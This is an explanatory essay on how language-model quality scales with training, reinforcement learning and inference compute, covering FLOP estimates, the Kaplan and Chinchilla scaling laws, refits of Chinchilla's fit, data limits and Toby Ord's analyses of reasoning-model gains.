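# Returns to Training and Inference Compute, and What Efficiency Gains Would Show About Compute and Output Quality

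## What does it mean for compute to give proportional returns?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To pick each token, the program uses its input and a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Models have from millions to over a trillion parameters, so this takes a lot of arithmetic. Compute is the amount of arithmetic done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

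More compute generally makes models better, but the gain is usually much smaller than the increase in compute. How much smaller depends on where the compute goes, how one measures "better", and whether a lack of compute was limiting the model in the first place.

### Where the compute goes

Developers first spend compute on pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The model starts with random parameters and predicts each token in up to trillions of tokens of text from the ones before it. After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss is the average error of the predictions. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

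Reinforcement learning comes later. The form most relevant here uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code that must run. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes text like the better attempts more probable.

Inference is running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but a user can still get better work by using more compute, either to let the model write out longer reasoning or to let it try a problem several times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, compares extra training to more years of schooling for an employee, and extra inference to more time on each task.

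A developer pays once for training compute, which consists of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but pays for inference compute with every task. The distinction is blurred because reinforcement learning requires generating a great deal of text, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of the recent shift towards inference depend on whether the extra generation goes to better service for customers or to a bigger training programme inside the laboratory.

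### Counting the operations

The usual estimates need only two numbers, the parameter count N and the token count D. Producing one token takes about 2N FLOP, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training must also work out how to change each parameter, and this backward pass costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put training at about 6N per token, which gives a total of

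C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A real example is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). The formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the training run. Generating one token with the finished model takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run therefore used as much compute as generating about 4.2 billion such answers.

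Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than pretraining. In a common set-up described in *sGPO* (2026), a model with N parameters uses about 10N FLOPs per token before overheads: 2N to generate the token, 2N to run it through a frozen reference copy of the model, and 6N for the update.

These are approximations, and they fail in known places. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only the active ones count. The formulas also leave out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, and its cost grows with the length of the text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for it. For a token with L tokens before it, the cost is

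2N + 4 × layers × heads × head size × L.

In a model of standard proportions, the added term equals 2N when L is about six times the model's internal width. For a width of 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens. Short chats stay far below this length, but an agent reading many documents may reach it.

The omission makes little difference for most training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the simple formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

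One can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20% to 60% for language model training. Meta used 16,384 chips for the Llama model, each with a peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. These chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak, but about 45 days at 60%, so the same hardware can do quite different amounts of work in the same time. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that memory capacity and the speed of moving data are the main limits for larger models, so cost may not track the FLOP count either.

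### Two questions in one word

"Proportional returns to compute" can mean that output quality grows in proportion to compute, so that doubling the compute makes the output twice as good. It can also mean that the returns to training and the returns to inference keep a constant ratio as both grow.

The answers can differ. Imagine a test on which ten times the training compute T always adds 10 points, and ten times the inference compute I always adds 5:

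score = constant + 10 × log₁₀ T + 5 × log₁₀ I.

Doubling compute here comes nowhere near doubling quality, but a tenfold increase in training compute consistently adds twice as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. A developer who cuts training compute tenfold loses 10 points and can recover them with two tenfold increases in inference compute, a factor of 100. That factor stays the same as long as both slopes hold. If the gains from inference level off while those from training continue, the factor needed grows, and past some point no amount of inference compute makes up for the missing training.

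The toy formula also assumes that the slopes are independent, which is doubtful. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gain in the initial move from base models to reasoning models came from enabling better use of inference. If so, reinforcement learning changes how much inference compute improves performance, which also changes the ratio.

### Four shapes of return

In the strict sense, returns are proportional when multiplying compute by some factor multiplies quality by the same factor. Under a power law, quality grows as compute raised to a fixed exponent, and an exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to quality. Returns saturate when quality approaches a ceiling, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

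The table applies each shape to an invented quality index that starts at 10. C is compute as a multiple of the starting budget. The last column gives the elasticity, which is the percentage change in quality for a 1% change in compute.

| Shape | Rule | 1× | 2× | 10× | 100× | Elasticity from 1× to 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 × C | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 throughout |
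| Power law | 10 × C^0.3 | 10 | 12.3 | 20.0 | 39.8 | 0.3 throughout |
| Logarithmic | 10 + 10 × log₁₀ C | 10 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 0.43, falling to 0.14 |
| Saturating | 25 × C / (C + 1.5) | 10 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 0.60, falling to 0.01 |

In the 10× column, three quite different rules give results within two points of each other, too close to tell apart given ordinary measurement noise. At 2×, the saturating curve is the best of the three. The rules separate only at 100×, so an experiment over a narrow range of compute is a poor basis for extrapolating over a wide one.

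When the measure is an error, such as loss, the power law has a negative exponent, so the error falls as compute grows. With an exponent of −0.3, an error of 10 would fall to 8.1 at 2× the compute, 5.0 at 10× and 2.5 at 100×. Real exponents for loss tend to be much closer to zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameter count lowered loss by only about 5%.

Strict proportionality is a demanding standard, and it cannot continue indefinitely on measures with a maximum score. If a model solves 20% of the problems on a test, its score could rise in proportion to compute only up to a fivefold increase, at which point it would solve them all. Whether returns are proportional therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

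### How to read a logarithmic axis

Charts of quality against compute nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. The logarithmic row of the table becomes a straight line on such a chart. The line looks like steady progress, which makes it easy to miss how much more compute each gain takes. Going from 10 to 20 points takes 9 extra units of compute, the next 10 points take 90, and the 10 after that take 900. Each point requires about 26% more total compute than the point before it.

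In the familiar plot of Moore's law, the vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line represents exponential growth and makes it look slower than it is. Forethought notes that when the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line makes the trend look better than it is. The essay's main example is the pair of charts OpenAI used to present its o1 model in 2024. They showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line with training compute and with inference compute, on axes that had no numbers.

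A straight line of this kind is also weak evidence of a clever method. Running a model repeatedly on the same problem and keeping the best attempt is brute force, yet it also gives a nearly straight line between roughly 20% and 80% of problems solved. Over a wider range the line bends into an S, because the score cannot pass 100%. Ord finds a similar straight line for a model trained with reinforcement learning when he plots its scores on a mathematics benchmark against the number of tokens it generated.

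When comparing models on a chart of score against compute, the compute each model used matters as much as its score. In the results OpenAI reported for the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 scored far higher than its predecessor, o1, but also used far more inference compute. o3's lower-compute setting used more than 10 times as much as o1's low setting, and its higher-compute setting used more than 1,000 times as much, at about $3,000 a task. Nobody had tested the two models with the same amount of compute, so the chart couldn't show how they compared on equal terms. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises a related problem with tests of AI agents. It points out that a single score doesn't show how much compute the agent could use before it had to stop, and that raising this limit changes the measured capability.

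A method that reaches every score with a third of the compute previously needed moves the whole curve on such a chart to the left by a fixed distance. Ord reads the step from the preview version of o1 to the finished one as roughly a shift of this size, though the data are noisy. He is more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher plateau. He compares a steeper slope to the effect of alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. The compute needed still grows exponentially, but the exponent halves, so the slope on the chart doubles.

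### When compute is the binding limit

A compute multiplier describes how far an innovation shifts the curve to the left. If the innovation cuts the compute needed for a given quality to a third, its multiplier is 3. Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier, so a developer with the same chips can act as if it had three times as many. The resulting gain in quality depends on the curve. With proportional returns, quality triples. On the logarithmic row of the table, it rises by 4.8 points regardless of the starting compute. On the saturating row, it rises by 6.7 points from the start of the row and by less than 0.3 from 100×.

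All this assumes that compute is what limits output quality. A bakery with more dough than its one oven can bake could double its output by adding a second oven or by switching to one that bakes twice as fast. But if it receives only enough flour for the original oven, neither change produces more bread. Similarly, output quality is compute-bound when more effective compute would raise it noticeably with nothing else changed.

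Low elasticity alone does not show that something other than compute is the limit. In the logarithmic row, elasticity is down to 0.14 at 100× compute, but doubling compute again still adds 3 points, the same as the first doubling.

Pretraining offers a precise version of the flour problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in model size, data or compute only "when not bottlenecked by the other two". Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss as a sum:

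L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which comes partly from having a limited number of parameters, N, and partly from training on a limited number of tokens, D. If the supply of useful text stops growing, a developer can still use more compute to train a model with more parameters, but the loss can't fall below E + B / D^β. Each additional chip reduces the loss by less as it approaches that limit.

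If returns are logarithmic, steady progress requires physical or effective compute to keep multiplying at a steady rate, and progress slows when that rate falls. If something other than compute limits quality, neither more chips nor more efficient algorithms will bring the gains expected from extrapolating the curve, and a forecast has to start from that limit instead.

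## How much does a model improve when its pretraining compute is multiplied?

Multiplying pretraining compute by ten removes about 30% of a model's reducible loss, and halving that loss takes between 50 and 90 times the compute. These figures come from formulas that researchers fitted to hundreds of training runs, most of them small by current standards. Forecasting how much useful work a model will do from its loss is much less reliable.

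### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they used the best model size for each compute budget, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. At that rate, doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They saw no sign of it flattening at the upper end, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

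"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 5.4 times the parameters but train on only 1.9 times the text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

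Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways: by comparing whole training curves, by varying model size at nine fixed compute budgets, and by fitting a formula for the loss. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as many of each.

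By this estimate, Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On a subset of BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher scored 54.4%.

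### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up, then changed one thing at a time and measured the exponent that links the best model size to compute. The figures here are for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

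| Set-up | Best model size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

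Kaplan's team had found 0.88, and reached 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. The decay schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected of causing the gap, made little difference. Most of the gap came from how Kaplan's team counted compute and from settings that made the smallest models perform worse.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had left embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, out of its parameter counts. This table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a very small model's. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, removed the embeddings from the parameter count and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used. They got an exponent for model size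 of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

The same simulation explains why Kaplan's exponent for loss looks so small. His formula has no floor, so it describes the fall in the whole loss, not just the reducible part. Pearce and Song fitted a formula of that kind to their simulated runs and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, near the 0.057 they quote for Kaplan's fit. Kaplan and Chinchilla therefore describe much the same curve at small scale. At large scale, Kaplan's formula implies that the whole loss keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage, while Chinchilla's implies that it levels off.

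Tuning also affects the slope. Porian and colleagues found that better settings lowered the loss substantially at small compute budgets but only marginally at large ones. A study that tunes its small models poorly will therefore overstate the returns to compute.

### Deriving the exponent

Chinchilla's formula, with the usual estimate of training compute, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β, where C = 6 × N × D.

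At a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the loss by 0.01 × α × A / N^α, and the missing tokens raise it by 0.01 × β × B / D^β. The best split is the point where these cancel out:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

This condition keeps the two reducible terms in a fixed ratio at every budget, so they have to shrink together. To halve the reducible loss, a developer must halve both. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute grows with the product of the two, so the total factor is 2^(1/α + 1/β). The same reasoning applies to any other reduction, which gives the general rule

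L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, or γ = αβ / (α + β).

The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, give a γ of about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss then takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, or about 91 times the compute. If returns were proportional, γ would be 1, and doubling the compute would halve the reducible loss.

Better estimates of the exponents are available than those printed in Hoffmann's paper. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in that paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. The new estimates differ from the printed ones mainly in the exponent for training data.

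| Fit | α | β | γ | Cut in reducible loss at 2× compute | At 10× | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 10.1% | 29.8% | 91× |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 10.2% | 30.0% | 88× |
| Besiroglu | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 11.6% | 33.7% | 49× |

Two mistakes made the original fit inaccurate. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the result was so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's very narrow error margins. Besiroglu estimates that margins this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

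The refit is also more believable because it implies about 20 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, which is what Chinchilla had and what Hoffmann's other two methods recommended. The original formula implies about 70. But each exponent in the refit has a standard error of about 0.02. If those errors are independent, halving the reducible loss takes between 42 and 57 times the compute, within one standard error either way.

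### What a cut in reducible loss amounts to

Only a small share of the loss is reducible. Under the refit, a model with Chinchilla's parameters and tokens has a loss of about 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor and 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.921, a drop of less than 3%.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a loss of 1.974 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 13.9%. After the tenfold increase it would be 14.6%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%.

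Differences in loss this small can accompany large differences in what a model can do. The same formula gives a reducible loss of 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for Chinchilla. Doubling the compute would produce about the same reduction, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

### How far the formula reaches

Few developers now train at 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run, which can justify a somewhat higher loss. By the refit's estimates, training at ten times the best ratio of tokens to parameters, with the same training compute, gives a model with less than a third of the parameters and raises the reducible loss by about 8.5%. A developer could offset that increase with 1.6 times the training compute.

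This practice does not seem to reduce the returns to compute. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models with budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP and as many as 2,200 tokens per parameter. They compared ordinary transformers, the standard design for language models, with xLSTM, an alternative whose compute grows more slowly with the length of the text. For each design, the exponent relating loss to compute stayed the same at every ratio of tokens to parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute throughout.

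Chinchilla's formula is less accurate when it has to extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a variant that couples the parameter and data terms, as Kaplan's formula did. On a full set of training runs from a collection called Farseer, Chinchilla's formula fitted with an R² of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit, but its error rose from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 2.46 on the most distant runs. The variant's error was lower inside the range, at 0.41, but almost as high on the most distant runs, at 2.32. When the formulas were fitted to a restricted selection of runs, the error on the most distant runs was 9.82 for Chinchilla's formula and 1.57 for the variant. A close fit to past runs therefore does not reliably predict the error at the next scale, and the choice of formula can matter more than the quality of the fit.

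Small experiments add another source of error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no scaling law. They found a rough one with 64 combinations but needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Even with this much tuning, Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

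### From loss to test scores

People pay for models that do tasks well, so the next step is to connect loss to success on tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simple model. Suppose an answer is right only if a language model gets T tokens in a row right, and its chance of error on each token is roughly the reducible loss R. Its chance of success is then about e^(−R × T).

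If an answer is 100 tokens long and the reducible loss R on such text is 0.05 per token, the success rate is 0.7%. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts R by 30%, successive increases raise the rate to 3%, 8.5%, 18%, 30% and 43%. The same 30% cut adds 2 percentage points at the start of this series and 13 at the end. A researcher who had seen only the early results could easily conclude that compute did not help with the task, and later that the ability had appeared suddenly. When the success rate is close to 100%, the error rate is almost proportional to R. Halving the errors then takes the same 90-fold increase in compute as halving R, as Fogelson and colleagues point out using the original Chinchilla exponents.

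Actual scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, even though real tokens are not independent and some matter far more than others. Fogelson and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who fitted such curves to results on BIG-bench and MMLU. Owen pooled models from different developers, which differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with that problem by treating each family of models separately, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests and looked for scores that rose together. A single measure of general capability explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family,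 this measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. The high R² is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it seems, because a family often has only three to five models, and a line fits almost any steadily rising curve well with so few points.

Researchers can also combine tests using the theory behind school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each candidate together. Fogelson and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues (2025) built a capability index for AI models in this way and found that it correlated strongly with the logarithm of compute. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index can still track improvement after models master one test. But newer models usually have better training methods as well as more compute, so if the index is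 plotted against compute for models of different dates, the slope includes some of the effect of better methods.

### Predicting models outside the fit

Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict the performance of models they had left out. From models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which take many steps, and they describe the prediction as precise. They also found that some abilities that seem to appear abruptly follow a smooth curve already visible in much smaller models.

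However, the GPT-4 result provides little evidence about returns to compute. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the prediction used the model's scores on simpler tests. The result shows that scores on one kind of task can predict scores on another, but a developer deciding whether to buy ten times as many chips would still need to know how the extra compute would change scores on the simpler tests.

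Performance on individual tasks also improves much less regularly than average performance. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Performance on some tasks fell with scale, and on others it fell before it rose. In a milder case, Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

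Predicting the top of an S-curve is especially hard. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to project test scores from model size, points out that noisy data rarely show where such a curve will start to level off until many points lie beyond the bend. It fits both straight lines and S-curves, and suggests that the straight lines probably give dates that are too early for scores above 90%.

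It may be more reliable to predict a model's loss and then infer its capabilities from models that have already reached that loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. This holds only for models trained on the same data, which rules out most comparisons between different companies' models.

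### When the text runs out

The calculations so far assume that a developer can always find more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, and that one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion.

Suppose a developer has 20 trillion useful tokens and can get no more. On Besiroglu's refit, this is enough text for a model of about 1.25 trillion parameters and a budget of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Up to that budget, every tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. Beyond it, all extra compute has to go into parameters, and the first tenfold increase removes 28%, the second 18%, and the third 10%.

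The first of these steps does surprisingly little harm, so a shortage of text need not bring improvement to an abrupt stop. A developer might not even notice the shortage from one new model's results. The calculation also leaves out training on the same text more than once. Hoffmann's runs all used less than one full pass through their data, so the formula can't be used to estimate how much a second pass would help.

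Tokens also vary in usefulness. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews many studies that found large amounts of redundant text in training sets. Removing it can help a model learn more from each token, which partly relieves the shortage. But the redundancy also means that the web contains less useful text than its raw size suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if their quality was high.

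### Have the returns declined?

Diminishing returns are built into the curves, so the dispute is about whether large models now improve by even less than the curves predict.

Those who think so often point to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large pretraining effort with gains that many users found modest. The shortage of text is a possible cause. Early hints also came from Hoffmann and colleagues, who saw slight curvature in the relation between loss and compute at their largest budgets, and from Porian and colleagues, who saw some as well. This curvature is weak evidence, because a loss with a floor must bend when plotted on logarithmic axes, and Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor fitted their tuned results fairly well.

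The opposing view is that the returns look disappointing only because people expected too much. At Chinchilla's scale, a tenfold increase in compute should have been expected to lower the total loss by a few per cent at most. Beck's constant exponents and the straight-line relation between capability indexes and the logarithm of compute both support this view, so the scaling laws seem to hold wherever researchers have checked them carefully.

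But these checks used budgets well below the frontier. Beck's largest run used about 1/450 of the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Chinchilla used about 1/65. The small runs don't guarantee that the exponent stays the same at larger budgets, particularly if the supply of good text changes.

Public results from the leading companies cannot fill this gap while the companies keep their training compute secret. For example, a developer's models might gain 10 points on an index with each tenfold increase in compute, until its newest model gains only 5. The returns may have halved, or the developer may have used only 3.2 times as much compute, in which case the returns have not changed. A gain of 10 points would be just as ambiguous, since half of it could have come from better methods or from reinforcement learning after pretraining. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need the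 compute and pretraining loss of several large models that one developer trained in the same way on the same data.

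## Does compute spent on reinforcement learning pay as well?

In the charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, ten times the reinforcement learning compute added about 16 percentage points to the score on a mathematics competition, while ten times the inference compute added about 30. Few other figures for leading models are public, and researchers disagree about whether these still hold. Controlled experiments on smaller models suggest that the returns to reinforcement learning compute depend heavily on the training method, the supply of problems and the pretrained model.

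### Learning from right and wrong answers

In a typical set-up, described by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems at each step. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO, a widely used method, then scores each answer by subtracting the average reward of the 16 answers to the same problem and dividing by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable.

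Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training reinforces the useless steps of a right answer along with the useful ones. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, although generating the answers took just as much compute.

Pretraining supplies far more information per unit of compute than reinforcement learning does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), another essay by Toby Ord, estimates the difference in bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a half-trained model can already predict much of the text, so for most of pretraining each token supplies about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a grade of right or wrong supplies at most 1 bit, and only after the whole answer is written.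 The early reasoning models wrote answers of more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses a million tokens for agent tasks that take a person over an hour. At that length, reinforcement learning supplies around a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, the verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08.

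Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in web text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. A checker that gives partial credit could also supply more than one bit.

This argument is also hard to use as an explanation for poor returns. If reinforcement learning always supplied a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP, the curve of quality against the logarithm of compute would shift right but keep its slope. The slope falls only if the information per FLOP declines during training, which happens when answers get longer. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Compute then grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps, and a score that rises with the logarithm of the steps has half the slope it would have if answers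 stayed the same length. Answers do tend to get longer in this kind of training, and Khatri and colleagues had to cut off overlong ones to keep their runs stable.

### How Ord compared the slopes

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord starts from two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The original charts have unnumbered axes, but Ord also found a version with relative values, which confirms that each chart covers a roughly 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

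The slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. In general, the factor for reinforcement learning is the square of the factor for inference, so ten times the reinforcement learning compute is worth about three times the inference compute. The 10,000 is a round number, and a rise of 33 points per factor of 100 in reinforcement learning compute implies about 4,300.

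He then checks the result against later models. A curve in OpenAI's launch video for o3 shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grows by four orders of magnitude, the first three for o1 and the last for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 from the o1 chart. In a separate comparison, o3 had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule also predicts.

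GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. This adds little evidence about the returns to reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has not said how much of it GPT-5 received. Ord can say only that the result is consistent with a further tenfold increase.

His comparison with pretraining is more speculative. Two earlier studies suggest that increasing training compute 100 times helps about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000 times. Squaring the inference factor gives the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning compute, so a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much. This estimate is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent were 1.5 instead of 2, the increase would be about 32,000 times.

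According to Ord, companies put so much compute into reinforcement learning despite its poor returns because they started from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. From that level, the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by only about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and the one after that by about 8.

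In July 2025 a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected that reinforcement learning could scale by perhaps another factor of 10 or 100 before further increases added substantially to total training compute.

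### Better answers or longer ones?

A reasoning model can improve by giving better answers of the same length or by giving longer ones, and slopes alone don't show how much comes from each. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two. He used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model and assumed that an earlier release, which users call Sonnet 3.6, was its base model. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far the base model's score fell below it.

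| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Answers on MATH were up to 30 times as long as the base model's, and the longest took about 30 times as much compute on every use.

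Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to training, based on a comparison of the base model with the reasoning model when its thinking mode was off. But even in that mode the reasoning model wrote about twice as much, so their estimate counted some of the gain from longer answers as a gain from training. Ord's line corrects for this. He acknowledges that a straight line is unreliable near 0% or 100%, but reports that with S-shaped curves the gain at equal length is still well below the gain from longer answers.

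A more basic objection is that the split depends on the order in which Ord counts the two gains. He first credits reinforcement learning with the gain at the base model's answer length, then assigns the remainder to longer answers. Suppose he had started by making the base model write 30 times as much. It had not learned to use that much reasoning, so it might have gained very little, and most of the 34 points on MATH would then have been credited to training. The 28 points require both the training and the longer answers. Ord's practical conclusion still holds, because anyone who wants those points must spend compute on long answers each time.

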